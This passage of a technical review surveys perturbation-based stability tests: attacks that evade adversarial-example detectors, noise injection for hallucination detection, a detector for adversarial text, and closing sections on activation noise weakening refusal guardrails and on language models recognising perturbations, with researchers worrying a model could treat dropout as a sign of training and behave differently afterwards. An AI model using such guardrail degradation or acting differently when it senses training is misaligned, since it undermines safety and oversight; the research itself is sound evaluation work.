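Here n is the number of layers, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. If four layers all have an error of 2, H equals log 4 and the score is zero. If three have an error of 1 and the fourth has an error of 5, the average is still 2, but the score is 0.78. The formula gives a higher score to one large error than to several moderate ones.

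Logit-layer testing alters the image. Yun and colleagues train up to six image transformations that change the hidden activations of ordinary images while leaving the predictions nearly the same. For each transformation, the score is

log(H_p · Δ_output / Δ_hidden)

H_p is the entropy of the original prediction. Δ_hidden is the average squared change in the activations. Δ_output is the squared distance between the new probabilities and a distribution that assigns 100% to the originally predicted class. The score is high if a small change in the hidden layers greatly lowers the network's confidence in its original answer. It also rises when the original prediction was uncertain, which can be measured without any perturbation.

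The table gives the AUROC of each score on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored the detector. AutoAttack runs several attacks in turn, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs.

| Attack | Recovery testing | Logit-layer testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
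| AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |

Combining the scores usually helped. But on ImageNet, against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the combined score reached 0.912, lower than recovery testing alone (0.922) or logit-layer testing alone (0.941).

The evidence for sudden jumps is mixed. Some attacks produced sharp peaks in the reconstruction errors at particular layers, but projected gradient descent and Square Attack produced smooth profiles more like those of ordinary images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks mainly affect the final step from the last hidden layer to the logits. They may be right, but this explanation makes the assumption hard to disprove, because every successful attack has to change the logits.

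For the aware test, they used Orthogonal-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system either flags or still classifies correctly. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy was 75.4% with an L-infinity limit of 0.01 and 33.7% with a limit of 8/255. BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large additional network, scored 88.4% and 13.8% at the same limits. Four older detectors scored 0% at the larger limit.

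The 33.7% figure overstates the detector's robust accuracy. In an appendix experiment, the attacker tried to evade only one of the two scores, although the detector still used both. Robust accuracy then fell to about 17%, whichever score the attacker targeted. Yun and colleagues take this as evidence that the two scores push the optimiser in opposite directions, which makes a joint attack difficult. But an attacker can choose the version that works best, so the detector's robust accuracy at this limit is at most 17.1%. It could be lower if different versions succeed on different images.

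### Detectors that only observe

Recovery testing runs the image through the network once, without perturbing anything. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) make the same kind of comparison in the opposite direction. They train a small network on ordinary inputs to predict a late layer's activations from parts of three earlier layers. They expect larger prediction errors on attacked inputs, because an attack has to turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output.

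This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.98 against attackers who ignored it, across six networks, seven attacks and two image collections. It added only 0.4 milliseconds per image. Methods that compared the prediction before and after altering the image did much worse in the same tests. For example, random resizing and padding averaged 0.66 on ImageNet. Detecting this kind of attacker therefore doesn't require perturbation, and some perturbation tests are much weaker than reading the activations.

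In the aware test, the attacker tried to fool a vision transformer while keeping the prediction error low. The AUROC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81. It was 0.81 whether the attack could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255 or up to 128. That is suspicious, because the larger limit allows every attack the smaller one does and many more. The detector also randomly reorders its inputs, which may have made the attack harder to optimise. A better search would probably lower the AUROC further.

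In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) show that an attack designed with the detector in mind can almost completely defeat detectors that only observe the network. They attacked four common detectors by targeting the score each one uses, two of which come from the logits or probabilities and two from the hidden activations. Between 97% and 100% of successful attacks evaded detection. On CIFAR-10, all four detectors had an AUROC of 0.03 or lower, which means that attacked images nearly always scored as more normal than ordinary images.

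Their own detector, which they call a verifier, is a second copy of the classifier trained on attacks designed to fool both networks. It flags an input if the verifier gives a low probability to the class that the original network chose. With a 5% false positive rate, it caught 39% to 47% of projected gradient descent attacks on three image datasets, and with a 1% rate, it caught 22% to 29%. Without training on attacks designed to fool both networks, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded detection.

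Because the verifier was trained only on attacks with an L-infinity limit, it often missed attacks with an L2 limit. When the L2 limit was 3.0, about 95% of attacks evaded it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but only 38% did on the third collection, STL-10. Part of this difference may come from the size of the images. In a 32-by-32 photograph, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, so the new limit allowed much larger changes. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the old limit already allows an L2 change of up to 5.2.

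The table shows what each detector perturbs when it tests an input. The results come from different networks, attacks and limits, so they don't form a ranking.

| Detector | What it perturbs | Attackers who ignore it | Attackers who target it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, as tested by Carlini and Wagner | Hidden units | 95% caught (CIFAR-10) | 2% caught |
| Log-odds test | Input | 99% caught | Under 2.2% caught |
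| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Input | 94.8% caught | Not tested |
| Yun and colleagues | Input, for one of two scores | AUROC 0.96 to 1.00 (CIFAR-10) | At most 17.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 |
| Mumcu and Yilmaz | Nothing | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Nothing | Not reported | 39% to 47% caught (L-infinity), about 4% (L2, CIFAR-10) |

Only the dropout detector perturbs a hidden layer. The newer methods alter the input or read the activations instead, so there is little recent evidence on how well hidden-layer perturbation resists an attacker who knows it is being used.

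### Random noise and the nearest adversarial example

A stability test could also help measure how vulnerable an untouched input is, if inputs that withstand more noise are also further from their nearest adversarial example. Ford and colleagues found roughly this relationship for input noise in ordinary image classifiers, as long as they could measure the error rate under noise. However, an input can withstand a lot of noise and still be very close to an adversarial example.

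Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and used gradients to look for a small adversarial change to each image. For every image where they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the adversarial change. Even the longest random changes mostly caused no mistake, although they made the aeroplane in one example hard to recognise.

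They explain this with a model of two classes. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres lie at a distance ε on either side of a flat boundary. The balls overlap heavily if ε is small. But in many dimensions, nearly every point in a ball is close to its centre when measured along any one chosen direction. Almost all the points therefore lie on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about ε. For points spread evenly through the balls, the probability of a mistake after a random perturbation of length up to δ is at most

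(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ε = 0.05, the classifier is wrong on about 0.3% of points. Random perturbations of length 0.5 raise this to only about 0.7%. A perturbation of length 0.1 straight towards the boundary changes the label of 99.7% of points. The formula's limit is loose at this size but tiny in higher dimensions. The limit is about 2 in a billion for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels and a random perturbation of length 2.5, which is 50 times ε.

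The comparison depends on how the noise grows with the number of dimensions, n. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed. If each dimension instead receives noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, the total length grows with the square root of n, and the probability of a mistake in their model approaches Φ(−ε/σ). When ε and σ are both 0.05, this limit is 16%. Hidden-layer tests usually fix σ for each unit, so widening a layer doesn't necessarily stop them from detecting a nearby boundary.

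Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random noise did little to reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial changes and substantially lowered its accuracy. A network can therefore become more stable under noise without becoming much harder to attack.

If a random change to the input flips a correct decision, an adversarial example certainly exists at that distance or closer, and usually much closer. But a small adversarial change may still exist even if none of the random changes tested flips the decision. A flip caused by noise in a hidden layer is weaker evidence than one caused by input noise, because there may be no input that produces the perturbed activations.

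### Sensitive hidden layers in robust models

Sensitivity in a hidden layer can be a poor guide to how much an input must change before the network's decision changes. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari and colleagues (2019) found that small perturbations of the hidden activations caused mistakes even in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs.

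In the linear case, the margin m and its gradient g with respect to the hidden activations give a hidden distance of m/|g|. The distance in the input also depends on how the earlier layers respond to changes:

input distance = m / |Jᵀg|

J is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to the input. Suppose two networks both have m = 2 and |g| = 4 in the same layer. The hidden distance is 0.5 in both, and noise in that layer flips both decisions equally often. If |Jᵀg| is 4 in the first network and 0.4 in the second, the nearest adversarial example is 0.5 away in the first and 5 away in the second. Adversarial training may make the earlier layers suppress harmful changes without making the later layers less sensitive to them.

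Hidden sensitivity is still relevant to real attacks. Kumari and colleagues used the weakness of the hidden layers to construct adversarial inputs, and found that further training against hidden perturbations improved the networks' resistance to attacks on the input. Some of the sensitive directions must therefore be reachable by changing the input. To find out whether a particular direction is reachable, an engineer has to search for an input change that moves the hidden layer that way.

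This also limits comparisons between models, because a lower average flip rate may only mean that a model's later layers are less sensitive. Ranking inputs by flip rate within a single network is more informative, but the ranking still needs to be checked by attacking a sample of those inputs.

### How the number of random samples changes the result

If a study counts an input as robust only when no run changes its label, adding runs makes the same network look less robust. An input with a true flip rate of 0.1% has a 97% chance of passing 30 runs, but only a 14% chance of passing 2,000.

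An optimised search finds a far more harmful perturbation than even a very large random sample does. In the layer of 4,096 units, the most harmful of 30 noise draws lowers the margin by about 1.6 on average, the most harmful of 2,000 by about 2.7, and the most harmful of a million by 3.9. An optimised perturbation of the same length lowers it by about 51.

The attacker also needs enough samples. If an aware attack on a dropout detector uses only five masks, it may find an image that is stable under those five but unstable under others. The detector will then look stronger than it is. To avoid this, the evaluator can increase the number of masks in the attack until its success rate, measured with fresh masks, stops rising. Averaging the gradient over more masks also makes it less noisy, which helps the optimiser.

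### A minimum test for a new detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend using a strong iterative attack, attacking the detector as well as the classifier, reporting both error rates, testing on more than MNIST and publishing the code. Seven of the ten defences they studied had no public code. The later results suggest some more specific requirements. Before accepting a claim that a sensitivity score detects attacks, an engineer should expect at least the following:

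1. **Simple comparisons.** The score should beat the softmax probability from a single normal run, and a detector that reads hidden activations without perturbing them. The test should include ordinary images that the network misclassifies as a separate group.
2. **Attacks of different depths.** Some should stop just past the boundary and others should go well beyond it. The test should cover both L2 and L-infinity limits, and at least one attack that works without gradients.
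3. **A detection rate at 1% false positives.** The threshold should come from a separate calibration set.
4. **A direct attack on the complete system.** If the detector combines several scores, the attacker should try to evade them together and one at a time. An image counts as a failure for the detector if any version succeeds. If the detector is random, the attack should average over many draws.
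5. **Evidence that the attack works properly.** Its success rate should never fall when the allowed change grows, and should approach 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit. If it doesn't, the optimiser is probably failing, and the result shows little about the detector.

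## Perturbing the hidden layers of language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers, computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and adds it to the text. A disturbance that changes one token therefore changes the input for every later token. If noise had a 0.5% chance of changing each token, 39% of 100-token answers would contain at least one change. Many of these changes would be harmless, such as "half of 2" becoming "2 divided by 2", so counting changed tokens is a poor test of stability. A language model's decision is instead stable if its answers from different runs agree in meaning or final result, even if the wording differs.

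Answers can also differ without any perturbation, because the software usually picks each token at random according to its probability. To compute the probabilities, it first divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. If three tokens have logits of 4, 3 and 1, the top one has a probability of 71% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the top token, so any disagreement between runs comes from the perturbation.

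### Ten noisy answers to one question

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, used activation noise to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. Their main example is Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023 with 32 layers, answering the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For each question, the method works as follows:

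1. Draw a list of random numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.07.
2. Generate a complete answer at a temperature of 0.5. At every token, add the same list to the activations of the feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, in layers 20 to 32.
3. Repeat with a fresh list for each answer until there are ten answers.
4. Extract the final result from each answer and measure how much the results disagree.

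Because the noise stays fixed within an answer, each answer comes from one slightly altered model. Liu and colleagues interpret these models in the same Bayesian way as the networks that dropout produces. The software can generate all ten answers in one batch, each with its own noise, so adding the noise caused no noticeable delay, though generating ten answers still takes more computation than generating one.

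The score is answer entropy. If a share p_j of the answers give result j, it is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

In one example from the paper, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. Two answers give the correct result, 3, and one gives 4. The paper reports an entropy of 0.275, which is the value in base-10 logarithms; in natural logarithms it is about 0.64. The choice of base doesn't affect the ranking of questions or the AUROC, but a threshold set in one base is wrong in the other.

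With ten answers and natural logarithms, the score is 0 if all ten agree, 0.33 if one differs and 2.30 if all ten differ. The answers can split in only 42 ways, so many questions get the same score. As with the flip rate, a mistake that the model repeats every time scores 0.

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Liu and colleagues group free-form answers with similar meanings, using numerical representations from BERT, an older language model. Grouping mistakes change the score, because two wordings of the same answer may count as a disagreement.

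### How much the noise helped

On GSM8K, noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. Accuracy, based on the most common of the ten results, was 23.64% without noise and 24.09% with it, a difference of about six questions. The paper counts a question as a hallucination whenever the most common result is wrong, so the label covers about three quarters of the questions, including those where the model made a simple arithmetic error.

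The table gives the AUROC without and with noise for all six models. CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA contains factual questions with short answers.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
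| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. The models write out their reasoning on GSM8K and CSQA but answer TriviaQA questions directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the steps of a longer answer.

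These gains depend partly on tuning. Liu and colleagues used validation questions to choose the noise size separately for each model and dataset. When they instead used one setting for Llama-3.2-3B on all three datasets, scaled to the size of the model's activations, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034. A single setting is more realistic for a system that receives all kinds of questions.

Noise seems to help in a way that a higher temperature doesn't. On GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no further improvement, but adding noise at 0.8 did. The entropy from noise alone and the entropy from temperature alone had a correlation of 0.58, so the two often ranked questions differently.

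On TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues also tried predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the generated tokens. Its AUROC was 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it, while answer entropy reached 0.751 with noise for Llama-2-7B. Anyone using answer entropy on short factual questions would therefore gain more by switching to predictive entropy than by adding noise.

### Skip connections and dropout

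Like ResNets, transformers have skip connections, so noise from several layers can accumulate in the running total that the blocks add to. Suppose nine layers each add noise with a standard deviation of s to this total. The standard deviation of the summed noise is 3s if the layers' noise is independent, because much of it cancels, and 9s if all nine layers add the same noise.

Liu and colleagues therefore use the same noise in every chosen layer. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, shared noise gave an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.802 for independent noise and 0.765 for no noise. But both kinds of noise were the same size in each layer, so the shared noise was probably larger in total. The experiment doesn't show whether larger independent noise would do as well.

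Uniform noise between 0 and 0.07 also raises every activation by 0.035 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.020. This average shift is the same in every run, so it can change the answers without making them vary between runs. On CSQA, noise centred on zero gave an AUROC of 0.723, close to the 0.728 for positive noise, so the method doesn't depend on the shift.

It's less clear which layers to perturb. In a separate CSQA test, adding noise to the upper layers raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.691, compared with 0.697 for the middle layers, 0.700 for the lower layers and 0.707 for all layers at once. The lower layers needed smaller noise than the upper ones. The paper attributes these results to Llama-2-7B, but its main results list 0.706 as that model's AUROC without noise and 0.676 as Llama-2-13B's, so one of the labels may be wrong. If 0.706 is the right baseline, adding noise to all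 layers hardly helped, and adding it to any one group of layers lowered the AUROC.

Many popular language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers. Liu and colleagues switched off 1% of the outputs in the upper MLP blocks while the model wrote its answers. Accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, whereas it was 70.8% with additive noise. They suggest that dropout can remove essential information, while small additive noise only slightly distorts it.

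Dropout at higher rates can also make a model less accurate. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) compares 19 transformer models with dropout on and off at test time, using a baseline rate of 10%. Ten were more accurate with it off. The worst affected was a model specialised in answering questions about a passage, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7% with dropout on. In the models that lost the most accuracy, performance dropped far more on memory tasks than on reasoning tasks. Disagreement between dropout passes may therefore reflect the damage dropout does to the model rather than the model's uncertainty about the answer.

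### Moving the last hidden state

Perturbations of a language model can also follow a gradient instead of random noise. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, perturb the last hidden state, the list of activations from which the model computes the logits for the next token. For each token in an answer, they find the direction that lowers its probability fastest, then move the hidden state in that direction in five equal steps, up to a total length of 20. They record how the probabilities change and how far the state has to move before a different token becomes the most likely. A small network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

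Perturbing the last hidden state skips all the earlier layers. The model computes the logits from that state with only a matrix multiplication, so the formula for the toy network gives the exact distance to a tie between two tokens. The test measures how decisively the model chose each token at the final step, but not whether small changes in earlier layers would have led to a different final state.

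Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. On multiple-choice questions, their method predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.771 to 0.833. LitCab, an earlier method that trains one extra layer to adjust the logits, matched it on the smallest model but reached only 0.653 to 0.782 on the others. On open-ended questions, their method's AUROC was 0.664 to 0.714, and an approach that fine-tunes the language model itself did better on two of the four models.

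Some of this performance comes from measurements of the undisturbed state, which the small network also receives. The entropy of the original token probabilities was one of the most useful of these measurements. A fairer test of perturbation would compare this network with one trained on the undisturbed measurements alone.

### Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

A long answer can be sound for ten sentences and wrong in the eleventh, and a single entropy score doesn't show where the mistake is. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, look for it by perturbing the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text when it enters the first layer. They keep the finished answer fixed, add small Gaussian noise to all the embeddings 20 times, and compute for each token x_t

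score(x_t) = variance of log P(x_t | perturbed earlier text)

Because the text stays fixed, a perturbation can't make the answer diverge. Each run also scores every token at once. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 runs took about 0.9 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds to generate the answer.

In one example, the model tracks football players who swap positions and writes "left" where the correct word is "right". The perturbation lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. It lowered the probability of "At", the first word of a sentence, from 0.252 to 0.248. Relative to its starting value, the probability of "left" fell more than six times as much. A confidence score would have flagged "At" because of its low probability, but the model had other good ways to start the sentence, such as "After" or "Now".

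Wen and colleagues then checked how often the 10% of sentences with the highest scores included the first wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, they included it in 40% of faulty answers. The figure was 45% for a variant that takes one gradient step to make the whole answer less likely, 27% for a method that perturbs the weights instead, and 20% for token entropy.

The advantage was smaller on newer models and harder questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gradient variant found the first wrong sentence in 32% of faulty answers from gpt-oss-20b and 36% from Qwen3.5-27B. The best method without embedding perturbation reached 23% and 30%, and random noise reached 26% and 29%. With 100 faulty answers per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

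The method was also poor at finding invented facts in biographies of celebrities, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68 across three models. A method that generates several biographies and checks which claims recur reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that an invented fact may depend little on the preceding text. If so, disturbing that text won't make the fact less probable. An engineer therefore needs different tests for mistaken reasoning steps and invented facts.

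These methods all require access to the model's internal numbers. An outside user of a closed commercial model can change the prompt and compare the answers, but can't add noise to a layer.

### Adversarial text

A word can't be changed by 1%, so attacks on text replace words or misspell them. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect these attacks by perturbing the input and reading a hidden layer. They studied text classifiers based on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older and much smaller language models that can, for example, label a film review as positive or negative.

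GPS first uses gradients to rank the words by their influence on the label. It then hides the 20 most influential words one at a time. The average of the last layer's activations over all the tokens serves as an embedding of the whole text. If e is this embedding for the full text and e_k is the embedding with word k hidden, the sensitivity is

s_k = 1 − (e · e_k) / (|e| |e_k|)

In a review that calls a film "severely awful", hiding "awful" gives a sensitivity of 0.014. After an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible", hiding "terrible" gives 0.028. On average, the sensitivity of attacked texts was about 1.9 times that of ordinary ones. A small network takes the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and determines whether to flag the text.

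The table shows detection accuracy, averaged here over three text collections and both classifiers. The last column is for an older detector that measures how sharply the classifier's error can rise when the input changes slightly.

| Attack | GPS | GPS with random words | Older detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 89.4% | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| BERT-Attack (replaces words to fit the context) | 83.2% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
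| DeepWordBug (misspells words) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 84.9% |

Hiding randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio of average sensitivities, 1.88, but much lower accuracy. The instability therefore doesn't seem confined to the words that matter most for the label, although those words make it easier to use.

GPS needs labelled examples of attacks to train its small network, and its performance sometimes dropped on attacks it was not trained on. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. After training on DeepWordBug, GPS had an F1 score of 0.943 on the same attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. If half the test texts were attacked, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667. For the other pairs of training and test attacks, F1 scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.915. None of the three attacks tried to evade the detector, so these results apply only to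 attackers who are unaware of it.

### Random noise and safety training

Noise can also affect whether a language model refuses harmful requests, a behaviour developers usually train in a separate stage after the main training. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that random activation noise weakened this behaviour in most of the models they tested, raising the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. Qwen2.5, however, went from coherent refusals to incoherent or missing output, and no noise level in between made it comply.

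This result shows that refusals can fail under noise that wasn't designed to defeat them. It doesn't show how well the models resist deliberate attacks. Someone who can only send text to a model can't add noise to its layers, and no text may produce the same noisy states. Someone with access to the activations could search for a more harmful disturbance than random noise, but the experiment didn't measure that risk. Qwen2.5's resistance to noise also doesn't imply that it resists harmful prompts.

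Anyone using noise to detect wrong answers should also check the noisy answers for safety. It's safest to use them only for the score and show users the undisturbed model's answer.

### Models that can detect the noise

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that language models can identify some perturbations of their activations. Stability tests normally treat the perturbation as a random error that the network cannot identify. The researchers tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, including Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. In each trial, they put two sentences in the prompt, perturbed the activations for one of them and asked the model which sentence they had perturbed. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%, compared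 with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also showed the models one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did less well. Olmo rarely answered "yes", even though it could usually pick out the perturbed sentence from a pair.

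Fornasiere and colleagues checked whether the disturbance simply made the models favour the perturbed sentence, or the word "yes", whatever the question. They asked unrelated questions under the same disturbances, such as which sentence was about animals or whether a sentence was in French. At the strengths they used, the models got at least 95% of the easy two-sentence questions right and rarely answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that perturbed sentences merely looked less probable.

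Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, also got better at naming the type of disturbance as its strength increased. According to their technical documentation, none of the eight models had undergone either disturbance in training. The researchers worry that a model trained with dropout might use it as a sign that it is being trained, and behave differently once the dropout is gone.

The noise levels were not extreme. Llama3.1-8B began to locate the disturbed sentence once the noise added to every layer had a standard deviation above 0.003. Liu and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.020 for Llama-2-7B, but they added noise only to the upper layers and used a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

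If the presence of noise can influence a model's answers, disagreement between noisy runs may partly measure a reaction to the test rather than uncertainty about the question. Fornasiere and colleagues haven't shown that this happens, because they asked about the noise directly and allowed only one-token answers. Their control questions show that models can detect noise and still answer easy questions correctly, but the researchers didn't test difficult questions, where answers are more likely to change and a stability test would be most useful.
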